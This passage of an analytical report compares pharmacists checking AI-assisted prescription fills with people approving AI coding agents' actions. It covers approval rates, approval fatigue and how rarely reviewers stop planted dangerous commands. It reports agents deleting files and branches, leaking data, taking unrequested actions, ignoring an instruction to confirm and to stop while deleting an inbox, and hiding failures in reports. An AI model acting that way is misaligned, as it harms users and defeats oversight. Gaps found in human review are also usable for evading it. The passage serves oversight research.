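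The opposite error is rejecting good advice. One cause is algorithm aversion, in which people stop trusting a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. The same people can make both errors. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations*, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the right ones.

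In the Michigan trial, pharmacists let through more wrong fills by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. Pharmacists with plain advice approved 27 wrong fills that the AI had correctly rejected and 7 that it had wrongly approved. With the uncertainty display, the numbers were 13 and 5. This is mainly because the AI rejected most wrong fills. Pharmacists with plain advice were still more likely to miss a wrong fill when the AI had approved it, missing 23% of those fills compared with 8% of the ones it had rejected.

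These counts don't show why a pharmacist followed the AI's advice or went against it. A pharmacist who approved a vial despite a red cross may have distrusted the AI, overlooked the cross or clicked the wrong button. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), a critique of studies of clinical AI, points out that counting agreement also misses cases where the advice only partly influenced someone.

### What the uncertainty display changed

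Signal detection theory, which Family used for pharmacists without AI, distinguishes between how well pharmacists tell wrong fills from correct ones (sensitivity) and how readily they reject fills (a lower criterion means more readily). The combined rates in the table give a sensitivity of 2.5 without advice, 3.0 with plain advice and 3.1 with the uncertainty display. The criterion fell from 0.36 without advice to 0.19 with plain advice and −0.11 with the uncertainty display. Both kinds of advice therefore seem to have improved sensitivity about equally, and the uncertainty display seems mainly to have made pharmacists readier to reject.

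Lester and colleagues similarly suggest that the histogram made pharmacists cautious by reminding them that the AI could be wrong. They add that these pharmacists rejected fills more often whatever the AI advised. However, when the AI wrongly rejected a correct fill, pharmacists with the histogram rejected it less often than those without, perhaps because a wide histogram helped them dismiss a weak warning.

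However, Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) report in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* that the histogram indicated high certainty when the AI approved a wrong fill. It therefore gave no specific warning of these errors. It also showed a solid green bar for every correct fill that the AI approved, yet pharmacists rejected 5.9% of these, compared with 0.8% under plain advice. They may have been more cautious in general, or some may have misread the histogram.

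The two groups of pharmacists also differed in age and experience. Those with the uncertainty display were on average 36 years old, and one of the 15 had worked for more than 20 years. Those with plain advice averaged 43, and five of the 15 had worked that long. Drug Topics' *Pharmacist Trust in AI Varies by Age and Training* (2026) reports on a study of 99 pharmacists in which the older and more experienced ones were more inclined to trust automation. The plain-advice group may therefore have been more willing to follow the AI from the start. The two groups' scores on a questionnaire about trust in automation did not differ significantly, but with 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

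In the manuscript they first submitted, Lester's team called the display a safeguard against the AI's wrong approvals but also wrote that it "may be confusing or misleading to pharmacists". In the published article, they report the same rejection rates and still call the display a safeguard, but leave out the criticism. Both descriptions fit a display that leads people to reject more wrong fills but also more correct ones.

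An earlier experiment, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), found that showing people an AI's confidence helped them judge when to trust it but had little effect on the accuracy of their decisions. One suggested reason is that people and the AI tended to be wrong about the same cases, so a person who doubted the AI had no better answer of their own.

A plain warning may have some of the same effect as a histogram. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from an AI that was wrong for one kind of pattern. People made errors on 29% of those patterns if they had been told nothing, 20% if they had been told that the AI was right 80% of the time, and 13% if they had been told, equivalently, that it was wrong 20% of the time. The warning did not make people less accurate when the AI was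 right.

### Decision times, eye movements and trust

Advice saved little time. Average decision times ranged from 4.8 to 7.6 seconds with the uncertainty display and from 5.1 to 9.3 seconds with plain advice, depending on whether the fill and the advice were right. Both groups were slowest when the AI wrongly rejected a correct fill. Pharmacists were faster with the uncertainty display than with no advice, except in those false alarms, but they were never faster with plain advice. Even saving a full second on each of the 1,215 prescriptions that an average community pharmacy fills in a week would save only 20 minutes.

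AI seems to save more time in order verification, where it can look things up. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, pharmacists reviewed 213 prescriptions in an average of 1.12 minutes each with a language model and 2.33 minutes without one. The system flagged prescriptions likely to have problems and retrieved the relevant package-insert information. But pharmacists who concentrate on flagged prescriptions may check the rest less carefully, and the shorter review time doesn't show whether the pharmacists in this study did.

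Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the eyes of the same 30 pharmacists through their webcams to find out whether they still looked at the pills when they had advice. The pharmacists looked at the photograph of the vial about as often with plain advice (4.3 times per check) as without advice (4.4), and more often with the uncertainty display (5.1). Between 19% and 26% of their fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, fell on the AI's panels. In about 42% of the checks with advice, they looked at the panel with the ticks first.

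Pharmacists also looked at the vial for longer when the advice was wrong, a median of 1.30 seconds against 0.81. This suggests that they noticed a conflict and checked again, though Tsai and colleagues take it as support for automation bias. Or the pharmacists may just have looked longer whenever they saw the red cross that marked a rejection. In each block, 16 of the 18 wrong recommendations were rejections, compared with 22 of the 82 right ones. A better test of automation bias would be whether people look less carefully when the AI approves a wrong fill, but the trial had only two such images.

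Kim and colleagues' 2025 study of the same trial reports how much the pharmacists trusted the AI, which they rated from 0 to 100 after every check. At the end, trust was higher with the uncertainty display, with a one-sided *P* value of 0.04 (a two-sided test would give about 0.07). Average trust over the whole session was 77 with the display and 70 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

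Trust fell more after an AI error than it rose after a correct recommendation. It also fell in the uncertainty group when the AI correctly rejected a wrong fill, probably because 16 of the 22 histograms in those cases showed a wide spread. One pharmacist said seeing red in the plot "made me double check". Showing uncertainty can therefore lower trust in good advice while making people check more carefully, so a trust rating is a poor substitute for a detection rate.

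After each check with AI advice, the pharmacists learned whether they had been right, so they could estimate during the session how often the AI was wrong. Without such feedback, pharmacists at work would take longer to notice that an AI had become unreliable, or that it was better than they had assumed.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

If the advice is on the screen from the start, pharmacists can use it as they examine the pills, and it doesn't interrupt them later. But they may anchor on it, starting from the AI's answer and adjusting it too little. Showing the advice only after pharmacists have made their own judgement is meant to prevent this. They may then defend that judgement, though, or false alarms may interrupt them so often that they stop taking the alarms seriously.

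*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier experiments with opposite results. Physicians diagnosed cases more accurately when the AI advice came after their first judgement. Veterinary radiologists did better when it came before, and they rarely changed their minds when it came afterwards.

Kim and colleagues then tested both arrangements with 50 pharmacists, who each checked 100 items without advice, 100 with advice on the screen from the start and 100 with late advice. The late advice appeared only if the AI disagreed with the pharmacist's first decision, and it prompted the pharmacist to confirm or change that decision. Trust ratings changed by an average of 15 points each time late advice appeared, compared with 6 points per check when the advice was there from the start. When late advice challenged a correct fill that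 the pharmacist had accepted, trust fell by about 18 points. The same error lowered trust by about 16 points when the advice was there from the start.

The article reports trust, not accuracy, but its counts show how often the pharmacists' first decisions were right in the late-advice block. The counts for the two kinds of AI error appear to be swapped. The design included 16 wrongly rejected correct fills per pharmacist, or 800 in all, which matches the 798 that the article lists as wrongly approved wrong fills, not the 90 it lists as wrongly rejected correct fills. With the labels corrected, these are the first decisions on wrong fills:

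| Wrong fills | Number | Pharmacist's first decision caught |
|---|---|---|
| AI detected the error | 1,045 | 950 (91%) |
| AI missed the error | 90 | 68 (76%) |
| All | 1,135 | 1,018 (90%) |

The pharmacists in the later study caught about 90% of the wrong fills before they had seen any advice. In the first trial, pharmacists without advice caught 81%, and those with plain advice caught 91%. The two studies used different images and most likely different pharmacists, and those in the later study got feedback after each check. Such differences can apparently change the detection rate about as much as plain advice seemed to in the first trial, so the AI may have contributed less to that trial's improvement than it appears.

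The pharmacists and the AI also tended to miss the same errors. They both missed the same 22 of the 1,135 wrong fills, or 1.9%. If their misses had been independent, the overlap would have been 0.8%. The estimate is rough because it depends on the corrected labels and on only 90 cases in which the AI missed the error. Many of the shared misses were probably look-alikes, since 93% of the classifier's misidentifications in this study confused medicines of the same colour and shape.

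The late advice contradicted 1,031 of 4,774 first decisions, and the AI was right in 194 of these cases (19%). In 95 of those 194, the pharmacist had accepted a wrong fill. If the pharmacists had changed those 95 decisions and no others, their detection rate would have risen to 98%. But in another 68 cases, the AI advised them to accept a wrong fill that they had rejected. The article does not report how often they changed their minds, so the net effect on errors is unknown.

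The researchers did measure accuracy. The registry entry, which Syfrah (2024) republishes, lists decision accuracy and reaction time among the main outcomes for 68 enrolled pharmacists, and the team posted results there in November 2025. The article on trust mentions a companion manuscript, but it is about demographic and eye-tracking results rather than accuracy. By November 2026, no article on accuracy from this study had appeared among the works citing Lester and colleagues.

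### A more accurate AI and rarer errors

Wrong fills and AI errors would both be much rarer in a pharmacy than in these experiments. Suppose that one item in 1,000 is a wrong fill and that the classifier wrongly rejects 1.54% of correct fills. It would then reject about 15 correct fills for every wrong one, so only about 6% of its rejections would be right, compared with 58% in the first trial. Checking those 15 again for 10 seconds each would add only two and a half minutes per 1,000 items. The greater risk is that pharmacists get used to false alarms and dismiss a correct one.

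The AI's approvals, by contrast, would almost never be wrong, so pharmacists would have little reason to examine a vial it had approved. The prevalence effect may weaken their check further. If they stopped examining approved vials, the detection rate would be the share of wrong fills that the AI rejects multiplied by the share of those rejections that pharmacists act on. Pharmacists with plain advice acted on 92% of the correct rejections. At that rate, the AI would have to reject at least 88% of wrong fills to match the 81% that pharmacists caught without it. If they acted on only 80%, the detection rate would be slightly lower than without AI, even if the AI rejected every wrong fill.

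## People approving the work of AI agents: logs, surveys and experiments

Software can record every request that a person approves, but not whether the approval was right. Planting errors, as was done in pharmacies, can show how often people miss them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve. By comparison, pharmacists caught around 80% of errors in most of the audits and planted-error tests. In a smaller experiment with everyday tasks, people stopped about 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions, so the detection rate seems to depend heavily on the task and the setting.

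### What waits for approval

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on the user's computer, such as reading a file, running a test or installing a program. In manual mode, it pauses and shows the user a permission prompt before running a command or changing a file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a session can run to hundreds of steps. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second AI model makes most of the approval decisions.

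Products differ in when they ask for approval and how the user can respond. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some that ask only when an action matches a fixed list of dangerous patterns and others that follow rules the user has written. Some let the user edit the action before approving it, or attach a comment.

A sign-off queue can also hold finished products, such as a code change, a reply to a patient or a report. The reviewer can then compare the parts of the whole result, but has more to read, and the agent has already taken the steps that led to it. Plans fall in between. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes Claude Code's Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and edits the intended steps before the agent takes any of them.

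### Approval rates in the logs

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 article. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Anthropic sees the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A 97% approval rate is compatible with both careful and careless review. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user rejects all 10, plus 20 harmless ones because a different approach would be better. A careless user rejects 30 requests at random and, on average, stops 3% of the dangerous ones. If *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous, a 3% rejection rate only shows that users caught at most 0.03/*p* of the dangerous requests. If 10% of requests were dangerous, users could have caught at most 30% of them, but if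 1% were dangerous, users could have caught any share from none to all.

The 97% also covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python script, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether. The users who trust the agent most may therefore account for few of the prompts behind the 97%. If people write rules mainly for commands they consider safe, the actions that still trigger prompts are riskier than the agent's actions as a whole.

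Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they don't simply approve whatever appears on the screen. But they often reject a plan to ask for something different, for example when a safe plan solves the wrong problem. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't show that people are 13 times as good at finding dangers in plans.

### Drafts that people rarely use, and code that they do

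Clinicians use AI drafts much less often than programmers approve commands. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the activity logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York, whose software drafted replies to patients' messages. They used 19.4% of the drafts, and the rate rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital system improved its instructions to the AI. The software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered, so 19.4% is presumably a share of the answered ones. If it were a share of all drafts, the clinicians would have used the draft for nearly every message they answered.

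*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In the pilots with real patients, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them.

Part of the contrast with the 97% probably comes from what happens after a refusal. A clinician who ignores a draft writes the reply themselves, as they did before. A programmer who refuses a command halts the task and has to explain what the agent should do instead. So clinicians may reject far more without being any better at spotting errors. Editing a draft doesn't prove that a clinician checked it carefully, since they can rewrite the greeting and leave a wrong dose in the next paragraph.

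Reviewing drafts also takes time. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which implies that a reply normally takes nearly five minutes. It warns that the mental effort of reviewing may cancel out the gain. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, that mistakes in the drafts can slow physicians down. A physician under pressure to save those 20 seconds has a reason to read the drafts less closely.

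Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sarkar in which experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. They may have been better at recognizing good code, or have given the agent better instructions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study of how experienced developers supervise coding agents. Some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, or assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Like a pharmacy's barcode scanner, these tests reliably catch the errors they cover but no others.

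Fewer permission prompts can mean more finished code to review. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes proposed for a shared project). If their colleagues have no extra time for reviewing, the average pull request gets a fifth less review time. Auto mode may explain only part of the 25% difference, because the most productive developers may also have been the first to adopt it.

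### Complaints about lost and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, most of them from the software site GitHub. In 158 reports, the agent had caused confirmed harm, such as deleting a home directory. The others described how an attack could work or a weakness. An AI agent labelled the causes, and the researchers checked its labels.

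Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports (36%). In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, so there was no check. The other main problem, in 31 reports, was a prompt that gave the user too little information. At least six reports involved both problems. So only about 30 of the 105 reports concern a prompt that somebody may have read and approved.

An uninformative prompt shows the command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code, and approving the request lets all of it run. Even an attentive user can't tell from the prompt what the script contains. A pharmacist would face the same problem if they had to approve a sealed, opaque bottle by its label alone.

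Like a pharmacy's incident reports, these counts include only what somebody noticed, so they are not error rates. Among the cases where the researchers could tell how soon the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately. That share is probably much lower for all harm, because some harm, such as a leaked password, may never come to light.

The reports also can't show how much riskier it is to switch the prompts off. Automatic approval figured in 28% of them, and about a quarter of Claude Code sessions start without prompts. These percentages can't be compared directly, because the reports cover 13 products over two years and Zhong and colleagues counted automatic approval only where they considered it a cause.

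### Testers who saw one dangerous command

In Anthropic's experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it had no effect.

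The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). The classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Developers at work may do better than the testers, who had no projects or data to lose and may have been keen to finish. The testers were also busy with another task, whereas the pharmacists in the planted-error tests were only checking. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and many real mistakes are harder to recognise. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that it was about to turn on by default. It didn't publish how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier rejected in this experiment, so readers can't tell how much of the classifier's lead comes from rejecting more commands of every kind.

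The published counts show that the testers would have added little to the classifier. They stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that it allowed (5%) and 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%), so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, as the pharmacists and the image classifier did in the Michigan experiments. If the testers had checked everything the classifier allowed, and had behaved as they did in the experiment, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

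Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model grading these sessions found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on systems where mistakes do more damage.

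### Everyday tasks and actions nobody asked for

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7, such as buying a lounge pass, went beyond them.

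One group had to approve or deny all 18 actions. For a second group, an AI model approved 8 harmless actions and left the other 10 for people to decide, including all 7 that went beyond what was requested. People in the third group first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They then decided the cases their rules left open. The table shows how often people approved the 7 unrequested actions when a prompt appeared.

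| Action beyond the task | Asked about every action | AI model screened first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Delete an old work timesheet for good | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
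| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who decided about every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and wrongly refused 5.9% of the necessary ones. Excluding the telephone call, which many would probably welcome, they blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions. Both rates are much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, likely because the prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and because supervising the assistant was the participants' only job. Another likely reason is that 7 in 18 actions were unrequested, whereas each tester in Anthropic's experiment saw a single dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 harmless ones.

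Yan's figures also show that an approval rate is a poor measure of how well people check an agent's actions. People in the experiment blocked well over half of the actions that went beyond the task. If only 1% of the actions had gone beyond the task, and people had judged each kind of action the same way, they would have approved 93.6% of all requests, almost the same as the 93% that Anthropic first reported for Claude Code.

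Fewer prompts did not make people stricter. Those who saw 10 prompts spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds for those who saw 18, but they blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions (53.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with its own rules saw 10.9 prompts on average and blocked the fewest, 20 percentage points fewer than the people who decided about everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). In 114 of 140 cases, people in this group had chosen "ask", so they still had to make most decisions when prompted, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps having their own rules made them feel protected. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the groups may not be fully comparable.

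In a questionnaire afterwards, all three groups said they had felt in control, and their ratings did not differ reliably. As in the pharmacy simulations, asking people how the task felt would not have revealed who let the most errors through.

### Whether reviewers agree on what is dangerous

An agent's work has no written prescription to check it against, so somebody first has to decide what counts as an error. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of the code). The agent also deleted branches on the shared server. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the user meant, and an outside reviewer might approve the deletion in good faith.

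Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tried to measure this kind of disagreement with 125 actions by coding agents. Turan used a language model instead of people to play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Each reviewer labelled every action as safe, as needing approval or as something to block. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which is usually called moderate.

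Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If *P* is the average share of items on which two reviewers agree, and *C* is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the usual proportions, then kappa is (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two reviewers agree on 70% of the actions, and chance alone would produce 37.5%, kappa is 0.325 / 0.625, or 0.52.

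Turan's result therefore doesn't measure how much human reviewers disagree. The three roles were meant to differ in risk tolerance, so some disagreement was built in. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71), while the pragmatic reviewer agreed less with each of them (0.42 and 0.47). Turan also chose mostly hard cases, including 54 ambiguous ones, such as installing a software package or deploying to a test server. People reviewing an ordinary mix of actions would probably agree more often.

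Still, a detection rate can depend strongly on who defines danger. Turan's own labels, which the study used as its reference, put 42 actions in the safe category and 83 in the other two. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe. At least 45 of those must be among Turan's 83, so this reviewer missed at least 54% of the risky actions by Turan's standard, though none by its own. In a real approval queue, some apparent misses will likewise be disagreements about acceptable risk. Such disagreements are unlikely to explain much of the 86% miss rate in Anthropic's experiment, where the commands were clearly dangerous, but they may matter for the phone call to the airport.

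### How much of approval fatigue has been measured

Approval fatigue is the tendency to start approving requests without reading them after seeing many, most of them harmless. Many people who write about agents treat it as established. Gomes and McPeak, in *Auto-review*, an article from the maker of the coding tool Cursor, write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point in a position paper, relying on other publications. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a possible failure. Zhong and colleagues attribute people's habit of switching off prompts to decision fatigue. This is plausible, but their reports can't distinguish tiredness from a reasonable wish to save time.

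Turan shows in a simulation that fatigue could make more oversight less safe. In one example, the simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer checks every action, 57% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checks only the riskiest 64% of actions, even though some dangerous actions then skip review. Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about people.

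The best direct evidence again comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved quickly from the start. This matters less if the researchers placed the command at random, but the article doesn't report how they placed it or how many testers were in each group.

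Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the misses, even if the whole fall in detection is real. The testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands early on and 95% later, so most would still have got through if the testers had stayed as alert as they were at the beginning. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage.

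The fall could also be a prevalence effect rather than tiredness, since 50 harmless prompts in a row lead people to expect another. A break should restore a tired reviewer's detection rate, but a reviewer who has learned that bad requests are rare will still know that after the break. Researchers could test the two explanations by planting several bad requests at random positions in each person's session and giving half of the people a break. Yan's session of 18 actions was too short to test either explanation.

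### From approving each step to watching

Switching off approval prompts may also be a sensible change in how people supervise. Anthropic's autonomy study found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops). Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong.

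There is a good argument for working this way in software development. Developers can run code to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version and undo most changes. Someone who reads 200 prompts one at a time may also fail to notice that the agent is solving the wrong problem, which is easier to see by looking at the work as a whole.

The rise in interruptions is less convincing evidence. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and they do leave about 91% of turns alone. Some increase would also occur simply because users who no longer see every prompt have to interrupt to object, when before they could refuse a prompt.

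Experienced users probably also interrupt more for other reasons. If switching prompts off were the only thing that changed with experience, a rough calculation from the four percentages implies that users without prompts would interrupt in about 21% of turns and users with prompts in only 1%. That large a difference is hard to believe. Experienced users may watch more closely or, as Anthropic acknowledges, give the agent harder tasks that need more guidance.

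Many interruptions happen for reasons other than catching mistakes. In about 32% of them, users supplied missing technical information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in about 3 turns out of 100. Like the approval rate, the interruption rate doesn't measure how many turns needed correcting.

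Watching is also harder when the agent works for a long time. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes in early 2026. It seems unlikely that many people follow the screen closely for that long, and Anthropic's logs don't show whether they do.

Interrupting an agent helps only if it happens before the damage. On Anthropic's interface for other companies' software, 0.8% of agents' actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a session of 200 actions would contain one or two on average. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway and did not stop when told to.

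## Designing a sign-off queue from the pharmacy evidence

A team designing a sign-off queue for an AI agent could start by assuming that its reviewers will catch around 80% of errors, as pharmacists do. That estimate is probably too high, because an agent's output is in most respects harder to check than a filled prescription.

### How far the analogy holds

A pharmacist compares the tablets with a written prescription, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that long texts and code often have no single correct answer. A reviewer of such output has to work out what a good version would look like before judging it, so pharmacy detection rates overestimate the share of errors the reviewer will catch.

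Even trained reviewers can disagree when they have no written answer to check against. In Utah, physicians at the company Doctronic review prescription renewals made by its AI system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The second physician therefore sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. But second physicians apparently saw only those cases, and when either physician's approval is enough, adding reviewers can only raise the approval rate. Disagreement can also make a detection rate look too low, because some recorded misses are differences of opinion.

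Checking an agent's work can also take longer than producing it. Pharmacists in Lester's experiment needed only seconds per vial, but a report that an agent writes in minutes can take a person an hour to check properly. If the reviewer has ten minutes, most of the report goes unchecked, so pharmacy rates are again too optimistic a guide to how many errors the reviewer will catch.

Wrong output may look just like right output. A wrong figure in a fluent report is more like a label error than a wrong tablet, so the 63% of label errors that Family's pharmacists caught is a better guide than 80% to how many errors a reviewer will catch. Even 63% may be too high. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy, and one in which agents' reports concealed failures.

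An agent can repeat one fault in thousands of items, like a dispensing robot with the wrong tablets in a cell. Suppose that 1,000 items share a fault and reviewers have a 5% chance of noticing it in each. On average, 19 items will leave before the first catch, and the team can then stop the others. The detection rate per item is too pessimistic for such faults, since it suggests that 950 will escape. It is far too optimistic if the reviewers can't recognise the fault at all, because checking another thousand items won't help them.

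Reviewers of an agent's work can run the code or ask where a figure came from, while a pharmacist can't easily test what is in a tablet. Where such checks are quick, pharmacy error rates may overstate how many errors reviewers would miss.

### When a more reliable agent lets more errors through

Suppose a team replaces an agent with one that makes a tenth as many errors per item, then gives it ten times as much work. The detection rates below are assumptions. The 80% is close to what pharmacists achieved, and the 50% comes from the earlier calculation for a checker who adjusts when errors become ten times rarer.

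| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 4% | 0.4% |
| Wrong items | 40 | 40 |
| Assumed detection rate | 80% | 50% |
| Errors that escape | 8 | 20 |
| Escaped errors per 1,000 items | 8 | 2 |
| Review time at 30 seconds per item | 8 hours | 83 hours |
| Review time per error caught | 16 minutes | 4 hours |

Both agents produce 40 wrong items, but reviewers catch a smaller share of the newer agent's errors, so they miss 20 instead of 8. To keep missed errors at 8 with 50% detection, the newer agent would need an error rate of 0.16%, one twenty-fifth of the older agent's.

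Each item from the newer agent is only a quarter as likely to go out with an error, but whether people are worse off depends on who would otherwise have done the other 9,000 items. If staff used to do them and let through more than 2 errors per 1,000, the total number of errors falls. If the work is new, such as messages nobody would have sent before, the total rises.

The result depends on the assumed detection rate. If reviewers still caught 80% of the newer agent's errors, they would miss 8, as before. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, they would miss about 35.

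The review time per caught error also rises sharply. A manager who sees that it takes four hours of review to catch one error will be tempted to cut the review, although those hours may be well spent if the errors are serious.

### Measuring the reviewers

A team can replace these assumptions with measurements by planting errors in the queue. About 250 planted errors would be enough to estimate the detection rate to within five percentage points, as calculated earlier. In a queue of 10,000 items, they would add 2.5% to the reviewers' work, or about two hours. Planting errors is also safer in software than in a pharmacy, because the system can block a planted action even if the reviewer approves it.

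The 250 planted errors would outnumber the 40 real ones by six to one. This may make reviewers more alert, but then the measured rate applies only while the planting continues. Someone also has to write believable errors, preferably based on the agent's real mistakes, and replace them as the agent changes, or reviewers may learn to recognise them.

Knowing the detection rate matters even more if the developer trains the agent on approvals, because each error a reviewer missed then counts as an example of good work. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this feedback loop.

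### Leaving exact comparisons to machines

When there is a right answer to check against, software can usually do the checking better than a person. In Poon's hospital, scanning every dose removed 96% of the errors it was meant to prevent. Software can also match the amount and account number of a payment with the invoice, or check that a coding agent has changed files only in the folder the user named. Turan similarly argues that where there is an objective truth, a team can measure both the person and the machine against it and use whichever does better.

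Software can also restrict what an AI system can propose. Another Utah pilot, by Nolla Health, lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A reviewer doesn't have to look for invented drugs, but the AI may still choose the wrong treatment for the patient. Doctronic's system has hard stops against dispensing controlled substances, but an outside test found potential vulnerabilities when users try to manipulate the system, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

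For software, a computer-checked proof can replace much of the human review. Somebody first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do for every permitted input. The agent then supplies the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a program called a proof checker checks every logical step. Unlike ordinary tests, which try only some inputs, the proof covers every permitted one. The checker rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it, so an agent can produce very long proofs without tiring a human reviewer.

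People still have to review the specification. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. A mistake in the specification is like an unsuitable prescription that the pharmacy fills correctly.

Writing a good specification takes skill and time, but reviewing it once can be much less work than reading every new version of the program. A proof also relies on assumptions, for example that the hardware works as described. The method is of little use for a letter to a patient, because nobody can completely specify a good letter.

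### Choosing what people review

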